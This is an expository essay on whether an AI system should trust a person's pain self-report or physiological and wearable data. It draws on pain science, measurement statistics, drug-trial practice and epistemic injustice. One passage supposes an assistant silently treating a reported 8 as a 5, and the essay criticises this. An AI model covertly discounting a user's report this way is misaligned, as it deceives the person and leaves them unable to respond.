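# Should AI systems trust a person's self-report or their physiological and behavioral data?

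## Pain, self-reports and signals

People can find out how someone else feels by listening to what they say or by observing their body and behavior. An AI system that talks with people and receives data from their watches, phones or cameras can do both. A *self-report*, or *report*, is what a person says about their own experience or how they score it. A *signal* is any physiological or behavioral data from which someone else infers that experience. When a report and a signal conflict, the system has to decide how much weight to give each.

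Suppose a person with chronic back pain tells an assistant, "It's an 8 today," on a scale where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. The person's watch shows a normal heart rate, normal sleep and a normal step count. The assistant could accept the 8, privately assume a lower number, or ask a question before doing either. The rating and the watch data conflict only if we assume that an 8 should show up on the watch, and much of the argument is about that assumption.

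Pain makes a good test case because clinicians have faced this problem for decades and the stakes are high. *Discovery and validation of biomarkers* (Davis, Aghaeepour and colleagues, 2020), a consensus statement from a US National Institutes of Health workshop, estimates that 50 to 100 million US adults live with chronic pain. It also reports that low back pain and headache disorders ranked among the top three causes of years lived with disability worldwide in 2017. *Beyond Pain Scores* (Larsson and Eriksson, 2026) cites recent estimates that chronic pain costs about 4% of gross domestic product.

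Treatment and compensation both depend on whether others believe a claim of pain. Davis (2016), in *Legal and ethical issues of using brain imaging to diagnose pain*, describes the case of Carl Koch, an American who burned his arm at work and sued his employer over the chronic pain that he said followed. A neuroscientist scanned his brain while stimulating each arm and reported that the injured arm produced a different pattern. The judge admitted the scan as evidence, and the employer settled for much more than it had first offered. Davis thinks the scan was poor evidence because it measured responses to stimulation rather than ongoing pain, it had no safeguard against deception, and nobody had shown that Koch's responses differed from those of healthy people. She considers it a graver error for a test to miss real pain, which can deny care to someone who is suffering, than to find pain that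 isn't there, which can lead to unwarranted payments and harmful treatment.

### The definition of pain

In 2020, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain for the first time since 1979. It now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". The word "resembling" matters for the back-pain case because it allows for pain without tissue damage, as long as the experience is like one associated with such damage.

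The 1979 version of the definition ended with "or described in terms of such damage". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) reports that critics objected to this phrase because it tied pain to speech and so left out newborns, people with severe intellectual disabilities and most animals. The task force that rewrote the definition dropped the phrase and added a note that verbal description is only one of several behaviors that express pain. IASP's account therefore allows for signals as well as self-reports, most obviously when a person cannot speak.

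For people who can speak, another note applies: "A person's report of an experience as pain should be respected." Earlier versions were stronger. The 1979 note said that if people regard their experience as pain, and report it as they would report pain from an injury, others should accept it as pain. IASP's 2019 draft for public comment still had "accepted as such and respected". IASP received 808 responses to the draft, and some comments on this note raised the problem of people who misrepresent pain for gain. The final version dropped "accepted as such".

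In *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, Cohen, Weisman and Quintner stress that respecting a report is not the same as believing it. They imagine a clinician who tells a patient, in effect, that the distress is real but doesn't fit the accepted definition of pain, so they need to find another explanation. (Milton Cohen also co-wrote the article by Raja and colleagues, so one of the dissenters helped write the work they dispute.) An assistant could likewise follow the note exactly and treat the person with the bad back courteously while still doubting their rating of 8.

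The philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, whom the task force consulted, had a related complaint that the 1979 wording confused what it is for someone to be in pain with how anyone can tell. It follows from the definition that pain is an experience, but the claim that a person's own words are the best evidence of that experience needs a separate argument.

### Pain and nociception

*Nociception* is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli. It starts in nociceptors, sensory neurons that turn intense heat, pressure or chemical irritation into nerve impulses. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (van Strien and Hollmann, 2025) describes how these impulses reach the spinal cord, where a network of neurons processes them, and then travel up several parallel pathways to many parts of the brain. Other pathways run down from the brain and can dampen or amplify the impulses.

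Nociception can happen without pain. A patient under general anesthesia feels nothing, yet Davis notes that instruments can still record nociceptive activity in the brain. People also often shift their posture to protect a joint without noticing any discomfort. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* adds that nociception can raise blood pressure or trigger a withdrawal reflex with no sensation of pain. This makes it hard to infer pain from pulse or blood pressure, because changes in them may reflect nociception that the person doesn't feel as pain.

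The standard example of pain without nociception is phantom limb pain, which people feel in a limb they no longer have. Electrical stimulation of the brain is a cleaner example, because the current can cause pain with no harmful stimulus to the body. The 2021 review *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes a study in which Mazzola and colleagues analyzed 4,160 stimulations in 164 people with epilepsy, through electrodes that doctors had placed deep in the brain to prepare for surgery. Only 60 of the stimulations, or 1.4%, produced a painful bodily sensation.

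Cohen and colleagues hold that nociception is necessary for pain, though not sufficient, and that nobody has convincingly shown an exception. In *Pain needs nociception*, Ingraham summarizes the fuller 2025 paper by the same three researchers and gives their side's explanation of phantom limb pain, which is that the nociception comes from the stump. But the researchers' case depends on defining nociception broadly, as the activation of a whole apparatus that includes the spinal cord, parts of the brain and the immune system. Under that definition, an electrode in the brain arguably activates the apparatus directly, so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. The brain stimulation results do look like a real exception under IASP's narrower definition, which is the encoding of harmful stimuli.

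Both views lead to much the same practical conclusion for the person with the bad back. A clean scan would not show that the 8 is false, and a normal heart rate is even less direct evidence. Van Strien and Hollmann list low back pain as an example of *nociplastic* pain, which arises from altered nociceptive processing without clear evidence of tissue damage or nerve disease. Raja and colleagues mention a similar mismatch in knee arthritis, where damage visible on a scan is a poor guide to the pain patients report.

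### Instruments for reporting pain

The 8 comes from the *numerical rating scale*, on which a person picks a number from 0 (no pain) to 10 (worst pain imaginable). It dates from the 1970s and takes a few seconds. The *visual analog scale* replaces the numbers with a line, often 100 millimeters long, that runs from "no pain" to the worst pain imaginable. The person marks a point on the line, and the score is its distance from the "no pain" end. The *McGill Pain Questionnaire* is longer and covers what the pain is like as well as how bad it is. According to *Medications for Managing Central Neuropathic Pain as a Result of Underlying Conditions*, the patient goes through 78 descriptive words in 20 sections, marks those that fit, and rates present intensity separately. A short form has 15 descriptors, each rated from 0 to 3.

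One measure of the quality of these scores is their *reliability*, the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. *Metric Anatomy of Pain*, a 2026 appraisal of pain instruments, gives reliabilities above 0.90 for the visual analog scale, above 0.86 for the numerical scale and above 0.75 for the current short McGill form. Suppose that scores in a group of patients have a standard deviation (a typical spread around the average) of 2 points. With a reliability of 0.86, the typical random error is 2 × √(1 − 0.86), or about 0.75 of a point. One patient's score of 8 would then be compatible with an error-free score anywhere between about 6.5 and 9.5, which is a wide range, although even 6.5 is a lot of pain.

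Davis, Aghaeepour and colleagues rate reports lower, calling them only moderately reliable, even after intensive training, and open to influence from context. Both assessments may be right, because reliability depends on the group and the conditions of measurement. Scores can also sort a group of patients consistently while the meaning of any one patient's score stays unclear. Griffin, Antoniak and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Imagined Examples of Painful Experiences Provided by Chronic Low Back Pain Patients*, with 149 people much like the one in the example. The participants scored their current pain, then imagined painful events and scored those too, so the researchers could see what the numbers stood for. According to the editorial *Advances in the Biology and Medicine of Pain*, the study showed that a score was not a reliably interpretable measure of one back-pain patient's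 physical pain at a given moment.

*Validity*, which is separate from reliability, is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. If each patient had a favorite number and reported it every day regardless of how they felt, the scores would be extremely reliable but almost useless for measuring pain.

### Kinds of signal

Brain signals of pain can be recorded with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. Autonomic signals, such as heart rate, blood pressure and sweating, come from the part of the nervous system that runs the body without deliberate control. Cameras can detect facial signals such as a lowered brow or tightened eyes. Movement signals include step counts, posture, limping and restlessness at night. A person's choices are also signals, such as whether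 they take the painkiller, cancel the outing or pay for more physiotherapy. The watch in the back-pain case measures heart rate and movement, and probably estimates sleep from a combination of the two.

A *biomarker*, or *marker*, is a measured biological feature used to indicate a state, a risk or a response to treatment. Heart rate, for example, can serve as a marker of pain. A decision to cancel an outing is a signal but not a biomarker.

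All of these signals have causes other than pain. Climbing stairs raises heart rate, and people cancel outings because of rain. The same problem applies to brain activity. Davis observes that every brain area that responds to harmful stimuli also has other functions, such as touch, attention or emotion, and van Strien and Hollmann likewise find no region that handles pain alone. It takes experiments to determine whether a computer can identify a distinctive pattern of pain across many regions.

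### Terms for testing a marker

Researchers train or test a marker against another measure, called the *criterion*, which in pain research is usually the person's report. Ploner (2026), for example, trained models on resting EEG recordings to predict the pain intensity that people reported. When both measures are numbers, researchers usually summarize how closely they rise and fall together with a *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variation.

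Other tests sort people into groups, such as those in pain and those not. The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a test ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. The chance that a flagged person has the condition depends on sensitivity, specificity and the *base rate*, which is how common the condition is in the group tested.

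Davis, Aghaeepour and colleagues give the example of a condition that affects 1% of a population and a test for it with 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the condition, and the test flags 98 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 people who don't have it, which is 198 people. Only 98 of the 296 people flagged, or 33%, have the condition. Lowering the sensitivity to 90% reduces that share only to 31%, but lowering the specificity to 90% reduces it to 9%. Similarly, if 1% of people lied about their pain and an assistant used a lie detector as accurate as the original test, about two-thirds of the people it accused would be telling the truth.

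### From pain to preferences

*Preference inference* means estimating what a person wants or values from their words, choices or reactions. An AI system needs it because instructions never cover everything that matters to the person who gives them. Someone who rates their back pain an 8 and asks for an easy day has not said whether to cancel lunch with an old friend. Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, what observers infer from their choices. As with pain, an observer has to infer something in the person's mind from their words and behavior. A normal step count might mean that the person's back hurts less than an 8 suggests, or that they had to walk a child to school despite the pain.

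### Three positions

The first position is that the person's report settles the question. Vollert, Pogatzki-Zahn and colleagues (2026) take this position on pain in *Why pain biomarkers cannot replace the patient experience*, where they say that self-report will always be the gold standard. The second is that signals may correct the report. Cohen and colleagues come close to this view when they let the clinician's findings prevail over the patient's claim to be in pain. The third is that an observer should combine the two. This is roughly Woo's view in *Towards a holistic understanding of pain in the biomarker age*. Woo thinks that markers can never prove or disprove someone's pain but can add to what the person says about it.

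## The case for giving the person's report the last word

Vollert and colleagues say that self-report will always be the gold standard, by which they mean the measure that researchers use to judge other measures. They call brain imaging important for understanding how pain works, but they object to using it in place of what people say about their own pain.

Woo, who partly disagrees with this position, summarizes the reasons for it. Pain differs greatly between people and between situations. Brain activity is also hard to interpret, because different patterns can produce the same experience and a single region can serve many functions. Functional MRI has technical limits too. Insurers or clinicians could also use a brain marker for pain to dismiss patients or deny them care.

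These are good reasons to doubt today's markers, but they don't justify the word "always". Scanners improve, and researchers can fit a model to one person's brain instead of looking for a pattern that everyone shares. Justifying "always" requires an argument that doesn't depend on the equipment. According to Woo, the editorial makes such a claim when it calls replacing reports with biological measures a conceptual mistake as well as an ethical risk.

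An argument for that claim could run as follows:

1. Pain is an experience.
2. Only the person in pain has that experience.
3. Everything that anyone else can observe is evidence of the experience's causes or effects.

If all of this is true, it seems that no signal can refute a sincere report. The person with back pain says 8 and means it, while the watch only has data about their pulse and their movements. (People who don't mean what they say are a separate problem.)

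### Is pain an experience?

The way people ordinarily talk about pain suggests that being in pain depends on what a person feels rather than on the state of their body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pain* compares two sentences, "I see a dark discoloration on the back of my right hand" and "I feel a sharp pain in the back of my right hand." If the speaker is hallucinating the discoloration, the first sentence is false, and they would take it back on finding out. If a doctor finds nothing wrong with the hand, the speaker has no reason to take back the second. Conversely, someone with an injured thigh who has taken a perfectly effective painkiller still has the injury but is not in pain.

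Even philosophers who treat pain as a kind of perception mostly accept this. In the 1960s and early 1970s, David Armstrong and George Pitcher argued that feeling pain is a way of perceiving tissue damage, much as seeing an apple is a way of perceiving it. But they identified pain with the experience and not with the damage, so in their view people who feel pain without any damage are wrong only about their bodies. The person with the bad back could have a kind of illusion about their spine and still be in real pain.

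Some philosophers disagree. *Bad by Nature* defends a theory that pains are bodily episodes that are bad in some way and have no essential tie to consciousness. If that were right, an examination could in principle find a pain that the person had missed. But the theory has to explain away the strong impression that pains are private and that people can't be wrong about them, and it conflicts with the IASP definition of pain as an experience. The first premise therefore seems safe enough to rely on.

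### What privacy does and doesn't show

The second premise is true, but it implies less than it might seem to. Nobody else can learn about your pain by feeling it, but they can learn about it in other ways. A father who sees his daughter shut her fingers in a car door knows she is in pain before she says a word.

According to Raja and colleagues, Peter Singer and the other philosophers who advised IASP's task force defined being in pain as having a particular kind of conscious experience. They also wanted the definition to come with a list of verbal, physiological, behavioral and neural signs of pain, and a clear statement that verbal description is not the only kind of evidence. One can therefore consistently believe that pain is private and that signals are evidence of it.

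### Reports are evidence too

The third premise has a more serious problem, because a report is also an effect of pain. Before saying "8", a person has to feel something, attend to it, compare it with the worst pain they can imagine and choose a number. Woo likewise describes all data about pain, including language, as expressions or representations of pain, not pain itself. If signals can't settle the matter because they are only evidence, reports can't settle it either, unless something else sets them apart.

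The premise is also disputed. Most philosophers who think that everything is physical hold that experiences are realized in the brain or the nervous system. If they are right, a good enough scan might record what the pain consists of, not just its causes or effects. Pain researchers Carolyn Berryman and Flavia Di Pietro argue instead, in IASP's *Is finding a pukka neurosignature for pain*, that imaging can at best provide correlates of some parts of the experience. They also criticize an IASP task force on brain imaging for ignoring the "hard problem" of how and why physical processes give rise to experience, though they acknowledge that their field is divided over it.

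### Can a sincere report be wrong?

Reports of pain would differ from other evidence if people could not be mistaken about being in pain. Philosophers call this *incorrigibility* or *infallibility*. The strict version holds that anyone who sincerely believes they are in pain must be in pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the belief has to come from introspection, since a belief about one's own mind that is based on what a friend said can easily be false. The converse claim, *self-intimation*, is that anyone who is in pain knows it.

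The best-known support comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that a state that feels exactly like pain is pain. This makes pain unlike an apple, because a wax apple can look exactly like a real one.

Kripke's argument shows that a feeling of pain can't be fake. It is less clear that the argument protects a person's *belief* about the feeling, because the belief and the feeling are usually two separate things, so the belief could be wrong. Goldstick (2023), in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, defends infallibility about pain and tries to close this gap. He asks how a true belief and the fact that makes it true could be the same thing, and proposes that a belief can sometimes be a desire. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has to allow for at least some errors. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and holds that people are prone to ignorance and error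 about their conscious experience in general, as *On the Unreliability of Introspection* explains.

Pains that go unnoticed are one possible source of error. Suppose someone has a headache, becomes absorbed in a film and notices the headache again when the film ends. The pain may have stopped during the film, or it may have continued unnoticed. People differ in how strongly pain holds their attention. In experiments Davis describes, some people did a mental task more slowly while in pain and others did it faster, and some people's minds wandered away from a painful stimulus while others stayed fixed on it.

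If pains can go unnoticed, self-intimation is false, and a sincere report of *no* pain can be wrong. But this possibility gives no reason to doubt someone who says they are in pain. An assistant that took unnoticed pain seriously would therefore have more reason to question "I'm fine" than "It's an 8."

In 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the ordinary concept of pain is contradictory. He said that common sense holds both that pain is necessarily awful and that people can't be wrong about their own pain. Yet some patients who have had a lobotomy or taken morphine say that they are still in pain but that it doesn't bother them. If they sincerely believe this and can't be wrong about it, then they have pain that isn't awful, which contradicts the first assumption. Dennett concluded that nothing fits the concept, so pains as people ordinarily understand them don't exist.

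Few people will want to go that far, and they can easily avoid it by saying, as the Stanford entry explains, that pain is *normally* awful rather than necessarily so. The patients' reports can then be true, and they show that pain has at least two parts, a sensation and its unpleasantness. On the 0-to-10 scale, a person gives only one number. An 8 might describe how strong the sensation is or how much the person minds it, and the obvious way to find out which is to ask them.

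Even if people had infallible knowledge of their pain, it would cover at most statements like "It hurts now," and most of what people say about pain goes further. A rating of 8 also involves a comparison with an imagined worst pain, and Griffin and colleagues' study of back-pain patients showed how unclear the result of that comparison can be. "It's been an 8 all week" relies on memory. "It's my disc" is a claim about the spine, and a doctor may well know better.

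### Who could correct it?

A more modest claim is that sincere reports can be wrong, but nobody else is better placed to correct them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of self-knowledge also separates infallibility from the broader idea that people have privileged access to their own minds. Suppose only one person saw a car crash, on a road with no cameras. She may have misjudged the car's speed, but an investigator who only points out that witnesses make mistakes doesn't have a better estimate.

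The case for self-report depends on how well the alternatives perform. Michael Robinson, a psychologist who has used brain imaging in his pain research for years, compares the two in IASP's *Brain Image Biomarkers for Pain*. His group measured the reliability of functional MRI and self-report in the same sessions, and found that self-report was highly reliable while the scans were only modestly so. The group then used machine learning to distinguish people with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread chronic pain, from people without it. Single ratings of pain or mood classified 90 to 100% of people correctly. The best classification from brain images used more than 50 regions and had an accuracy in the 70% range.

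The comparison is less impressive than it looks. Fibromyalgia has no conclusive laboratory test, and doctors diagnose it largely from what patients tell them, so pain ratings had an advantage in identifying people who have it. Robinson's result on reliability doesn't have this problem. Reports are also more practical to collect. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* largely concedes that in the vast majority of cases, it is much simpler to ask patients about their pain than to scan them.

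The modest claim is easier to defend than infallibility, but it makes self-report the gold standard only as long as nothing better exists. To argue that self-report should always have the last word, its defenders would need to show that a marker can never be more accurate than the reports researchers used to train it. The claim also doesn't help when a person can't report at all. Davis, who is skeptical of most uses of brain scans for pain, thinks a good test would be enormously useful for those patients.

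People can still correct their own report when it has the last word. If someone rates their pain as an 8 and the assistant asks whether that is the pain right now or the worst moment of the day, they might say, "Right now it's more like a 6."

### The ethics of demanding proof

Davis uses the word "painometer" for a brain scan that is supposed to show whether someone is in pain, and she considers it equivalent to a lie detector. Her main argument is that requiring the scan suggests that patients may be lying and makes them responsible for proving that their pain is real. She expects this distrust to cause stress for patients and their families, friends and coworkers.

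Requiring proof would also burden some people more than others. Brain scans are expensive and often unavailable outside major cities, and many people can't have them because they have a pacemaker, are pregnant or suffer from severe claustrophobia. Davis adds that brain data, like genetic data, can reveal risks and future behavior unrelated to the claim in question, and that legal protection for brain data is less developed.

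Berryman and Di Pietro go further, writing that a patient's report of pain "should not be subject to doubt". They were responding to the task force's suggestion that imaging could be particularly valuable when a person's words and behavior conflict. An assistant faces this kind of conflict when the watch looks normal. They point out that doctors once used X-rays to decide whether someone really had back pain, and they fear that doctors will repeat the mistake with brain images.

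Davis concedes that a very accurate test could help doctors choose a treatment and help honest patients get through a legal or insurance system that doubts them. Woo emphasizes in his reply to Vollert and colleagues that many patients ask for objective tests for that reason. Volunteering for a scan to convince an insurer is different from having to pass one to be believed, although voluntary scans can become a requirement once insurers come to expect them.

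The ethical argument holds even if some reports are false, as long as routine doubt does more harm than the occasional false report. This makes it stronger in one way than the conceptual argument, but also more dependent on the setting. If an assistant that already receives data from a watch quietly treats the reported 8 as a 5, the person doesn't face a demand, a test or an accusation. But the assistant has still treated them as an unreliable witness, and this is worse in one way than openly questioning them, because they don't know it happened and so can't answer.

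### Testimonial injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when a listener gives someone's word less credibility than it deserves because of a prejudice about the speaker's social group. *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* repeats her example of a white police officer who stops a Black driver, asks whether the car is his and, out of racial prejudice, doesn't believe his truthful answer.

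Such prejudice can easily affect how people judge chronic pain, because a listener has little to go on besides the person's report. *The downgrading of pain sufferers' credibility* quotes the writer Elaine Scarry's observation that having pain may be the clearest example of certainty, and hearing about someone else's pain the clearest example of doubt. Bornemann-Cimenti (2026), in *Inaudible and invisible*, reviews evidence that some groups are doubted more than others. Hoffman and colleagues found that a substantial proportion of white American medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and white people, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those beliefs predicted lower ratings of Black patients' pain and less accurate treatment recommendations. Other research found that observers tend to judge women's pain as milder than men's when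 both report the same level, and to attribute the difference to exaggeration or emotional expressiveness.

Disbelief also affects what people report later. The philosopher Kristie Dotson uses the term *testimonial smothering* for cases in which speakers cut their testimony short because they expect a listener to misunderstand or reject it. Bornemann-Cimenti describes a study of patients with medically unexplained pain in which repeated dismissal led to silence and eventually to withdrawal from care. Checking reports against signals could therefore make the reports worse evidence. If people learn that the assistant second-guesses high scores, some may inflate their scores to compensate, and others may stop giving any.

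Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen question whether the medical literature on epistemic injustice (the broader category that includes testimonial injustice) is coherent and has enough evidence behind it. Færge and colleagues reply that insisting on quantitative measures first restores the ranking of knowledge that the concept was meant to expose. That reply is not very satisfying, since a claim about how often clinicians wrongly disbelieve patients needs numbers. But the findings on race and sex don't depend on Fricker's theory and are just as troubling without it.

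Two other criticisms concern failures that have little to do with disbelief. Wiggleton-Little argues that some clinicians accept that a patient is in pain but aren't moved to do anything about it. De Souza Campos and De Luca-Noronha describe "inquisitive inertia", in which a clinician doesn't bother to ask the questions that would bring out a fuller account. An assistant could believe everything the person says and still fail in both ways. It could record a pain rating of 8, express sympathy and never ask where it hurts or what has changed since yesterday.

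Testimonial injustice alone doesn't justify giving the report the last word. Fricker defines it as giving a speaker less credibility because of prejudice, and she allows that some speakers, such as known liars, deserve less. Someone who doubts a report because of good evidence, and would doubt anyone else's on the same evidence, does not commit this injustice. *Undermine Sufferers' Testimonies to Avoid Social Impacts of Pain* describes how credibility checks protect institutions against people who fake pain. The same checks wrong some honest people. How to weigh that protection against that harm depends partly on how many people in a given setting are faking.

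Bornemann-Cimenti adds that a rule to respect reports may achieve little on its own. In practice, people need a diagnosis to get time off work, material support and freedom from suspicion. An X-ray can confirm a broken leg, but when pain has no visible cause, as in much chronic back pain, the patient's word is the only evidence. A doctor who believes them may still be unable to give them a diagnosis that an insurer will accept.

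### Reports in drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new painkiller in the United States, relies on self-report. *Development of Non-Opioid Analgesics for Chronic Pain* (2026), a revised FDA draft that is not legally binding, recommends that a chronic pain trial's primary endpoint, the main result by which it succeeds or fails, generally be the pain intensity that patients report. Companies generally measure this on a 0-to-10 scale.

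The FDA recommends that participants record their pain scores at the same time every day, preferably in an electronic diary that timestamps each entry. If they need *rescue medication*, an extra painkiller that the trial allows when the pain gets too bad, they should enter a score just before taking it. The FDA prefers ratings of current intensity to ratings of relief, because relief ratings depend on how well patients remember their earlier pain. This fits the philosophical point that people have a better claim to authority over a present feeling than over a remembered one.

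Each participant's result is the difference between their average pain score over the 7 days before the trial assigns treatments and their average over 7 days at the end of treatment, usually 12 weeks later. Suppose a participant's scores are 8, 7, 8, 6, 7, 8 and 5 in the first week, which average 7, and 5, 6, 4, 5, 7, 4 and 4 in the last week, which average 5. The result is a drop of 2 points. Someone who compared only the 5 from the first week with the 7 from the last week would conclude that the pain had gotten worse.

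Averaging helps because random errors partly cancel. If errors on different days are independent, averaging seven scores reduces the typical error from about 0.75 of a point, the earlier estimate for one score on the numerical scale, to 0.75 ÷ √7, or about 0.28. Real errors on neighboring days are probably related, which makes the gain smaller. Subtracting the first week's average from the second's also removes a participant's consistent bias. If someone always scores the same pain 2 points higher than other people would, both averages are 2 points too high, and the difference between them is unaffected.

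Neither step removes the effect of expectation, since people who expect a drug to work may report less pain whether or not it does. Trials deal with this by randomly assigning participants to the drug or a comparison treatment, such as a placebo, without telling them which they have. The FDA wants at least one trial of this general design for a first approval in chronic pain.

The FDA also encourages companies to measure activity, sleep and daily functioning, which can serve as secondary endpoints, as can the amount of rescue medication participants take. It suggests that companies consider using biomarkers to make drug development more efficient. For instance, a company could use a genetic marker to enroll people who are likely to respond to a drug, which would allow a smaller trial. The agency doesn't propose replacing the pain score with a biomarker.

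The case for the person's report rests partly on definitions. *Neuroimaging-based pain biomarkers* explains that the FDA and the National Institutes of Health share a glossary that distinguishes biomarkers from clinical endpoints, which measure how a patient feels, functions or survives. A painkiller that changed a brain scan but left patients feeling just as bad would have failed at its purpose.

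The FDA's approach is good evidence that reports are the best available measure of whether a drug relieves pain. It is weaker support for giving the last word to one person's score on one day. The trials use daily diaries, averages and placebo groups because individual scores are noisy and open to influence. A trial can also tolerate some participants who exaggerate, since random assignment tends to spread them across both groups. An assistant that hears "It's an 8 today" has one score and no comparison group, although it can ask again at the same time tomorrow.

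## The case for letting signals correct the report

Averaging a week of pain scores reduces random error, but not a bias that pushes every score in the same direction. If researchers know the cause of the bias and can find a signal it doesn't affect, they could use that signal to estimate how far off the reports are. An assistant might then have good reason to think that someone who sincerely rates their back pain an 8 is closer to a 7.

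Researchers who study biomarkers, drug trials and the economics of wellbeing have collected much of the evidence for errors of this kind. In *Pain Biomarkers*, a slide presentation from around 2018, the neuroscientist Tor Wager attributes pain reports to nociception, but also to people's prior beliefs, their emotions, the setting and their decisions about what to communicate. He develops brain markers that respond to some of these influences and not others. In *Neuropathic pain clinical trials*, Finnerup, Haroutounian and colleagues investigated why newer trials of drugs for neuropathic pain, which comes from nerve damage or disease, estimate smaller benefits than older trials did. Some economists who study wellbeing doubt that researchers can compare or average the numbers people give.

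Their remedies are mostly modest. Wager notes in his slides that nobody had yet extensively validated a brain model of chronic pain. Robert Dworkin, who worked on the study with Finnerup, told McGill University that research on placebo groups provides a basis for better trials. The economists mainly propose statistical checks and extra survey questions. Cohen and colleagues would let a clinician's findings overrule one person's report, and letting a signal do the same goes well beyond these remedies.

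Correcting the report also requires distinguishing worry that changes the pain from worry that changes only the rating. If worry makes a person's back hurt more, a rating of 8 is correct, even though the same back would have been a 6 on a calmer day. A signal should lower the 8 only if worry made the person choose a higher number for the same pain.

### Other people's ratings

Koban, Jepma and colleagues (2019), in *Different brain networks mediate the effects of social and conditioned expectations*, tested whether other people's opinions change pain ratings. They applied brief, painful heat to the calves of 36 healthy volunteers, 96 times each. Before each burst, the volunteers saw ten marks on a rating scale, supposedly the pain ratings of ten earlier participants. The researchers had invented the marks, clustering some sets low and others high, and neither kind predicted the temperature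 that followed. The volunteers rated how much pain they expected, felt the heat, and then rated the pain from 0 to 100.

Changing the invented marks from low to high made a larger difference than an extra degree of heat. At 49 °C, the regression coefficient for the marks was 4.78, with low marks coded as −1 and high marks as 1, which implies a gap of about 9.6 points between the two conditions, or about one point on a 0-to-10 scale. An extra degree added about 7.6 points. In the Paris Brain Institute's *How social expectations influence pain*, Koban recalls that the team had expected people to realize quickly that the marks were useless, but the marks' influence stayed strong throughout.

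A later experiment helps explain why. Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, used a similar design over three days and analyzed pain ratings from 95 people. The effect of the marks shrank only modestly. The researchers modeled how people updated their expectations after each burst of heat:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (pain felt − pain expected)

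A learning rate of 0 means people ignore the surprise, and a rate of 1 means they adopt the latest rating as their new expectation. People had a higher learning rate when a surprise agreed with the marks. Suppose someone sees high marks and expects a 60. If the heat feels like an 80, a learning rate of 0.6 raises their next expectation for high marks to 72. If it feels like a 40, a rate of 0.2 lowers it only to 56. (These rates are made up.) In the model, expectations had about a fifth of the weight in the next pain rating, and the heat had the rest. The false information could therefore keep producing pain ratings that seemed to support it.

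High marks may have made the heat hurt more, or they may only have led people to give higher ratings. Koban and Wager (2015), in *Beyond conformity*, found that high marks raised both pain ratings and skin conductance, a measure of sweating, in 60 volunteers. People don't usually sweat more just to agree with others, so this suggests more than conformity. Yazdanpanah and colleagues report that their participants' ratings still followed the actual temperature, which wouldn't have happened if people had only copied the marks. But someone who sees high marks may brace for the heat and sweat more without feeling more pain.

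The brain evidence is mixed. In the 2019 experiment, the marks had no significant effect on either of two brain markers. One, the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS), is a pattern of activity that Wager and colleagues trained to predict how painful people find harmful stimuli. The other, the SIIPS, is meant to capture influences on pain besides the strength of the stimulus. By contrast, *The influence of social signals on the self-experience of pain* describes an experiment by Yoshida and colleagues in which other people's average ratings altered brain activity in regions where it correlated with pain intensity.

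There is also a case in which people's reports seem to have changed without a change in the pain itself. *Increased Pain Communication following Multiple Group Memberships Salience* describes an experiment in which people reported more pain after researchers drew their attention to several groups they belonged to, rather than one. Activity in two brain regions involved in pain didn't rise with the number of groups. The ratings fit a possibility the researchers had considered, that thinking about one's groups makes people more ready to communicate pain.

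Even if the whole one-point shift were a reporting error, it would be hard to correct in any one person's report. An assistant would need to know what that person had heard about other people's pain and how easily it sways them. Yazdanpanah and colleagues estimated each participant's susceptibility separately from odd and even trials, and the reliability of these estimates was only 0.32 to 0.50 across their three tasks. Their participants were healthy people judging a few seconds of heat. Someone with years of back pain has much more experience to weigh against a stranger's opinion, although they may also have heard many more opinions.

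### Expectation in drug trials

People who take an inert pill often report less pain afterwards. *Increasing placebo responses over time in U.S. clinical trials of neuropathic pain* (Tuttle, Tohyama and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 84 trials published between 1990 and 2013. On average, pain ratings fell by 18% in the placebo groups and 35% in the drug groups. The improvement on placebo grew over the period, while the improvement on drugs stayed about the same. As a result, the drugs' advantage shrank from 27 percentage points in 1996 to 9 in 2013. For a patient who starts at the average score of 6.4, the advantage fell from about 1.7 points to 0.6.

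The placebo response grew only in the American trials, which had also become larger and longer. Both features were associated with bigger placebo responses. Other evidence complicates this explanation. *A meta-epidemiological study on the reported treatment effect of pregabalin* found that the drug's measured benefit for nerve pain had declined over time, though its authors doubt that the drug had become less effective. The size and length of those trials had stayed constant, and no feature of the studies or participants explained the lower pain scores on placebo. *The temporal trend of placebo response in migraine prevention* found that the response in trials of preventive drugs rose until the mid-2000s and then leveled off.

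These results are why trial designers worry about self-report, but not all of the placebo response is error. Tuttle and colleagues use the term for everything that happens in a placebo group, including natural recovery and *regression to the mean*. Suppose someone's pain varies between 4 and 8 from week to week and averages 6. They are most likely to look for a trial during a bad week, so they enter at 8 and are back at 6 a month later. This counts as a 25% improvement on placebo, even though the pill did nothing and both scores were accurate.

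Vollert, who defends self-report as the permanent gold standard, has also studied the placebo response. In *Placebo and nocebo responses in painful diabetic neuropathy*, Frisaldi, Vollert and colleagues combined 21 trials with 2,425 patients on placebo and found that pain intensity fell by an average of 1.54 points. This finding is consistent with his defense of self-report, since a person can improve for reasons unrelated to a drug and report the improvement correctly.

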